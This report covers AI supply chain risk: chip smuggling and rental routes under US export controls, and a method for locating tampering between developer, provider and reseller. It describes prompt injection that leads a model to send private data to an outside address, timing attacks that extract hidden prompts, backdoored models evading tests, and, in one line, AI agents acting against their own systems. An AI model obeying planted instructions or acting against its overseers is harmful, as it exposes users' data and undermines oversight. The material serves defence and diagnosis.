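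The compromise of the LiteLLM gateway library in March 2026 affected companies at several stages of the supply chain. Corbet (2026), in *The many failures leading to the LiteLLM compromise*, traces the attack to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The attack on software for the customer's end of the chain therefore harmed a company near the beginning. LiteLLM's developers had used Trivy to make their releases safer, so the case also shows that a security check can create a new risk.

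A second check therefore helps most if it depends on different people and equipment from the first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this idea to treaties, with six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses functions built into AI chips, and others use external devices that oversee the chips. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. If a hidden circuit defeated the functions inside a chip, an engineer who knew about it could still report it.

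### Why diversion follows the cheapest route

Someone who wants to use AI without permission can choose among several routes, which provide different things.

| Route | What it provides | What the taker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Computing power at home | A building, electricity, and a model to run or train |
| Rented chips abroad | Computing power at a distance | A willing data center, and a model to run or train |
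| Stolen weights | A finished model | Chips to run it |
| An account with a provider or reseller | Answers from a finished model | Neither chips nor weights, unless the taker wants to build a model of its own |

A rational taker chooses the cheapest route that serves its purpose. A criminal who wants help with a few programs can buy an account, while a company that wants to train a new flagship model needs a large cluster of chips.

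Suppose a company rates the burden of renting chips for a project at 100, counting money, delay and legal risk, and the burden of smuggling them at 175. Closing the rental route raises the company's burden by 75, which may or may not be enough to make it give up. Closing the smuggling route first would have changed nothing, because the company was not using it. The benefit of closing a route therefore depends on how burdensome the next easiest one is. Closing a popular route can also push more companies toward other routes, which may have fewer safeguards.

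### Evidence that takers switch routes

The history of US chip controls fits this pattern. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that, a year after the first restrictions, Washington stopped Chinese companies from ordering through overseas affiliates. Many of them then began renting chips in Southeast Asia. This is only weak evidence of substitution, since demand for computing power was growing everywhere and rentals might have increased anyway.

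Stronger evidence comes from a temporary US export restriction. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license to export NVIDIA's H20 chip to China. According to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. When the government lifted the restriction in July, gray-market demand appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

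Legal rentals rose after the same restriction. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites people familiar with the arrangements who described a steady shift to foreign data centers from April 2025. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled NVIDIA chips before the controls took effect. This fits the substitution theory, which predicts that a company with enough chips would not change how it gets compute, but one company is weak evidence.

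Another possible explanation for the H20 episode is that NVIDIA's much more powerful Blackwell chips became available at about the same time. Gray-market buyers wanted Blackwells most, and some would presumably have wanted them even if the H20 had remained on sale. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates cannot separate the two explanations, because its model already assumes that sellers could move more chips during the H20 restrictions.

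Demand can shift when buyers merely expect a new rule. In early November 2026, a scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive made tighter controls seem likely. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve chips in foreign data centers, while traders in China began stockpiling smuggled ones. Buyers feared losing both routes, so demand for each rose at the same time.

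The Commerce Department's rule of November 16 then closed much of the rental route. Six months earlier, Tan (2026) had predicted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to consider data centers in the United States. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* now reports that Chinese companies are exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. Industry insiders call these arrangements risky and doubt that companies will find large enough clusters, so the prediction has only partly come true.

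Such a shift could even help the US government. Tan suggests that Chinese companies have probably preferred third countries because Washington can more easily collect intelligence inside its own borders. A rule that pushes them into American data centers would move their work where the government can get better evidence.

A shift to Chinese chips would have the opposite effect, since no American exporter or inspector would be present at any boundary. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want, so this route cannot yet replace the others.

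The routes are also imperfect substitutes because they help with different stages of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to affect late training first, and limits on remote computing to affect the large early training runs that flagship models need. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

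Owning a model's weights does not remove the need for chips either. DeepSeek and Moonshot both own their models' weights, but DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November 2026 to free chips for training, and Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July.

Some companies use several routes at once, so growth on one route is poor evidence that a company has left another. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, for example, describes ByteDance as planning to spend more on NVIDIA chips where possible while also expanding overseas. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly domestic chips and chips rented through the cloud. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling equals a little under a quarter of that total, so even a complete end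 to smuggling would leave most of the supply in place.

### Attacks across several boundaries

Attackers can also combine weaknesses at different boundaries. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an application that looks up documents, adds them to the user's question and sends everything to a commercial model through an intermediary. It has four problems:

1. Hostile instructions on a web page enter the model's context along with the text the application wanted.
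2. The application follows them and sends private information from the context to an outside address.
3. Another customer of the same service works out the application's hidden instructions from small differences in response time.
4. The intermediary switches to a cheaper model and overstates the number of tokens.

Zhou and colleagues present this as an attack across four boundaries, although they assign no numbered boundary to the second step. It is a hypothetical example built from known attacks. Only the first two steps depend on each other, and the other two could be carried out by people with no connection to the web page's author.

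The combination still makes diagnosis harder because different faults can produce the same symptom. Suppose the application's bill triples. The intermediary may have inflated the token count, or the hostile page may have made the model do unnecessary work. In one experiment cited by Zhou and colleagues, decoy problems hidden in retrieved text made reasoning models up to 46 times slower without changing their answers. A customer who checked only the answers and the bill could easily blame the wrong party.

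Protections can also fail when combined. A service may store its processing of text that many requests share and reuse it. This makes those requests faster, but the timing can reveal what someone else has sent. An audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 found this reuse at eight of them, and seven shared the stored results between customers. Hardware that hides prompts from the machine's operator might not hide them from another customer who can measure the delay. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested such hardware together with this reuse, and they conclude that a guarantee proven at one layer does not hold when that layer is combined with others.

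### Testing one boundary at a time

An investigator locates tampering by testing what crosses each boundary in turn. The fault lies between the last boundary where the result is sound and the first where it is unsound. For example, if the provider's answers are sound when they leave its API but unsound when they leave the reseller, the fault lies with the reseller or the connection between the two.

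A customer can start at its own end of the chain and bypass one more stage with each test.

| Test | If the answers become sound, the likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| Send the bare question to the reseller, without the application's instructions and documents | The customer's own application |
| Send the question directly to the provider | The reseller |
| Run the same weights on a trusted machine | The provider's software, settings or hardware |
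| Run a fresh copy of the weights from the developer, after checking its signature | The previous copy of the file |
| Run a checkpoint from earlier in training | The later part of the training |

Anyone can run the first two tests, but the third and fourth require access to the weights, and usually only the developer has earlier checkpoints. A customer using a closed model can therefore determine whether its own application or the reseller is at fault, but cannot distinguish a fault in the provider's machines from one in the training.

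If tests are expensive, the investigator can start in the middle of the chain and rule out about half of the remaining stages with each test. Finding the fault among nine stages then takes at most four tests. This method works only if there is a single fault and its effect remains visible at every later boundary.

The investigator also has to keep the exact request that failed. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, so a different request might produce a correct answer at every boundary. Some faults appear only when two stages work together. For example, testing the model on a trusted machine would miss the HAMLOCK attack, because that machine wouldn't have the altered chip.

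### Telling the origin from the symptom

Research on software made of several AI components offers a more precise rule. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralized AI services, examines the inputs of every component that fails a check. The component caused the fault if all its inputs were valid, and inherited it if any input was invalid. *TRUST* also has a category for reviewers who approved invalid work. A supply chain needs that category too, because a data center that accepts a server with altered firmware did not cause the fault but still needs to fix its own check.

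*TRUST* treats inherited failures as resolved once someone repairs the origin. That may be true of a program that runs again from the beginning, but it is not true of model weights. Deleting a poisoned web page, for example, does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

*SETA* (2026) warns that blaming the first component that fails in a sequence can also be misleading. An early stage may deviate slightly without affecting the answer, while a later stage causes the damage. *SETA* disturbs the inputs, observes how deviations spread, and divides the blame among the components in proportion to their estimated influence. For a suspect model, an investigator could similarly correct one deviation at a time and see whether the answers improve.

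A fault at one stage can also trigger checks at later stages. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for systems that retrieve documents before answering. Some of its checks compare a stage's output with the user's original question, so they flag the stage even if it faithfully processed bad input. The tool therefore uses the results from all stages to identify the one at fault.

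Experiments suggest that detecting a failure is much easier than finding its origin. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), five AI models diagnosed faults in AI agents from different kinds of logs. With three kinds of restricted logs, 97.9–99.0% of their guesses pointed to where the problem became visible, downstream of its origin. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the best guess was the right component in only 20–31% of cases, and three guesses included it in 27–45%.

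Those experiments involved software agents whose components ran within one system. An AI supply chain is probably harder to diagnose, because its logs belong to different companies and may cover years. A customer can partly compensate by running new tests, which the models reading finished logs could not do.

### A worked case

Suppose a company buys access to a model through a reseller, and the company's assistant starts getting simple questions wrong. Before testing anything, the company assigns a 0.5 probability to the reseller being at fault and 0.5 to all other stages combined. It then sends the failed questions directly to the provider.

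If the reseller is at fault, the direct query should pass with a probability of 0.95, because a good model occasionally gives a bad answer. If the fault lies elsewhere, the query should pass with a probability of only 0.2. It might pass, for example, because the fault is intermittent or lies in the company's own application, which a direct query bypasses.

The query passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, gives:

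probability that the reseller is at fault = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.475 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 0.83

The remaining 0.17 is still too much for an accusation, but the company now knows where to look next. Had the query failed, the reseller's probability would have dropped to about 0.06:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.025 ÷ 0.425 ≈ 0.06

A second direct query that also passed would raise the probability that the reseller is at fault from 0.83 to 0.96, if the two results were independent. They might not be. If the provider had a fault on Monday and fixed it on Tuesday, every direct query on Wednesday would pass, and each pass would wrongly raise that probability. The company could avoid this error by sending the same questions through both routes at the same time and comparing the answers with a two-sample test. It should also send the bare questions through the reseller,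 to rule out a fault in its own application.

### Where the method breaks down

The procedure needs a result at each boundary, but some are often missing. A missing result widens the bracket and should never count as a pass. Sometimes an investigator can at least put an upper limit on what could have gone undetected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, describes a verifier checking a data center's declarations about its chips' work. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier confirms 90% of them. The remaining 720,000 would not be enough for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, but seven such data centers together would have just enough, so the verifier has to account for all of them.

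Self-reported evidence is hard to trust because the party under suspicion often writes the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes physical inspections to confirm what countries declare, and notes that such access can often replace technical checks that do not exist yet. Counting missing chips also relies on physical access. Customers of a hosted model rarely have a comparable right to inspect.

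A boundary also provides less evidence when one company controls both sides of it. A shipping record signed by an independent sender and receiver contains two accounts of the same event. If the sender and receiver belong to the same group, its head office could have both accounts falsified with a single instruction.

Ownership can hide such links. The Business Times reports that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Financing a company does not necessarily mean controlling it, and the filings contain no sign that anyone falsified a record. Still, an auditor who relied on a data center's checks of its customers would want to know whether one of those customers had helped pay for the data center.

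Insiders cause similar trouble, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that these may include AI agents acting against the very systems they run in.

The probabilities are the easiest part of the method to misuse. Nobody measured the 0.95 for each of the six stages or the 0.5 for the reseller. Published audits of resellers and hosted models are only a rough guide to these values, because auditors chose which services to study and a customer who is already getting bad answers is in a different situation.

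The table repeats the calculation for a direct query that passes, using other starting values, so an analyst can at least see how much the conclusion depends on the guesses.

| Initial probability that the reseller is at fault | Result if the query passes 20% of the time when the fault is elsewhere | Result if it passes 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

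In four of the six cases, the reseller is the more likely source of the fault. A company that cannot justify its starting values should therefore run another test before it cancels the contract.
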